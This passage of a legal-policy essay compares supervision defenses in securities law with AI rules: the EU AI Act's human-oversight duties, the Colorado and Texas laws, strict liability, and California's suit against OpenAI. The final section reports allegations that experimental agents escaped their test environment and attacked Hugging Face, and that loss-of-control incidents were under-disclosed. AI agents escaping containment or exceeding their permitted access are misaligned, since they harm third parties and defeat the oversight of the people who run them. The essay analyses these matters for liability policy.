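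They describe the rules as unchanged, which would mean only the regulator differed. But the transferred firms were no longer subject to the SEC's compliance rule, which applies only to SEC-registered advisers. Losing that duty could therefore explain some of the increase, although the link with state regulators' resources suggests that enforcement mattered a good deal.

Other studies suggest that supervision is only one way to reduce misconduct. Charoenwong and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Clifford and Gerken, who found that complaints fell by 29 per 10,000 when firms let brokers keep their clients on changing jobs, which gave brokers a longer-term interest in those clients. That drop is about as large as the effect of the change in regulators. In 2020, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied a licensing exam that regulators had revised to cover less about rules and ethics. People who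 had passed the earlier version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later, which is some evidence that training can affect conduct.

None of these studies can show whether the defense itself works. Every U.S. broker-dealer has had it since 1964, so there are no firms without it to use as a comparison. The best evidence concerns oversight by regulators, and a firm's oversight of its own staff might have smaller or larger effects.

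A direct test would also have to account for undetected violations. In the invented brokerage example, the defense leads the firm to monitor, and violations fall from 10 to 8 while detected violations rise from 2 to 4. A researcher who counted only detected violations would conclude that the defense had doubled misconduct. Researchers could avoid this error by randomly auditing AI agents' decisions in places with and without a defense, because the auditors would look equally hard in both.

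### Where current AI laws fit

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that directly requires human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

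These duties resemble Rule 3110 more than the defense in Section 15(b)(4)(E), because a company can breach them before anyone suffers harm. The Act contains no safe harbor for reasonable supervision. A company can argue that its measures were proportionate, and authorities must consider how careful it was when they set a fine. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

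Companies do not yet have to comply with most of these duties. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline for the eight listed categories of high-risk use, such as hiring and credit, to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duties for the eight categories. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. The European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026). Even then, an agent that handles refunds for kettles would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so Lind's employer would have no duty under Article 26 to give her enough time.

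Colorado's 2024 AI law came much closer to the securities approach. As enacted, it required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. A company that kept a risk-management program, assessed its systems' effects and gave the required notices would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The state's attorney general could rebut the presumption, so it gave less certainty than a safe harbor. The law also included a separate defense for a company that found and corrected its own violation and followed a recognized risk framework. In 2025 Colorado postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while legislators argued about rewriting it. The original text is therefore more useful as an example of this design than as a guide to companies' current duties in Colorado.

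The Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026 also has a defense. A company can use it if it discovered the violation through testing, through somebody's complaint, or through an internal review while following a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following a framework is not enough by itself. This is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend, because it removes some of the penalty for looking for violations. But most of the law's prohibitions on private companies require intent, and Lind's retailer did not intend to cheat anyone over descaling. A company whose supervision was merely careless would often not need a defense.

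Strict liability has made less progress, at least in its pure form. The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, and would not cover a customer who only lost $90. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for the especially dangerous risks of advanced AI, along with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries their models cause to people not using them.

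Plaintiffs are already suing AI companies before legislatures have chosen a liability standard. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Evidence of careful supervision would help OpenAI against the negligence claim but matter less against the strict liability claim. Even there, courts deciding whether a product's design is defective often ask whether a safer design was practicable, which is close to asking whether the company was reasonable.

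### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, may produce the first detailed ruling on whether a developer's safeguards for its own AI agents were adequate. It concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by experimental agents that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by the public. Neither law contains a reasonable-supervision defense.

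The state's allegations nevertheless resemble those in *Kolar*. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, did not follow its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Under a rule like the securities defense, OpenAI would have no defense if someone there had seen the signs and ignored them. If everyone had missed them, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable monitoring system would have alerted someone to them.

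No court has ruled on these allegations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Those changes show that better safeguards were possible, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI should have seen the need for them before July, since almost any company improves its controls after an accident.

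The suit also shows how monitoring can produce evidence against a developer. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the company did mislead the public, the state has good reason to use the larger number. But a developer that had kept no count would have had no number to give, and other developers may notice this. A defense that rewarded companies for finding and reporting such incidents would give them a reason to keep counting.

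The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to deter companies in this industry. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. The court orders may matter more, because a judge who ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests properly would have to specify what that required. If the case settles, as most supervision cases in securities law do, the two sides will choose those requirements themselves, and other developers won't know whether a court would have demanded more.
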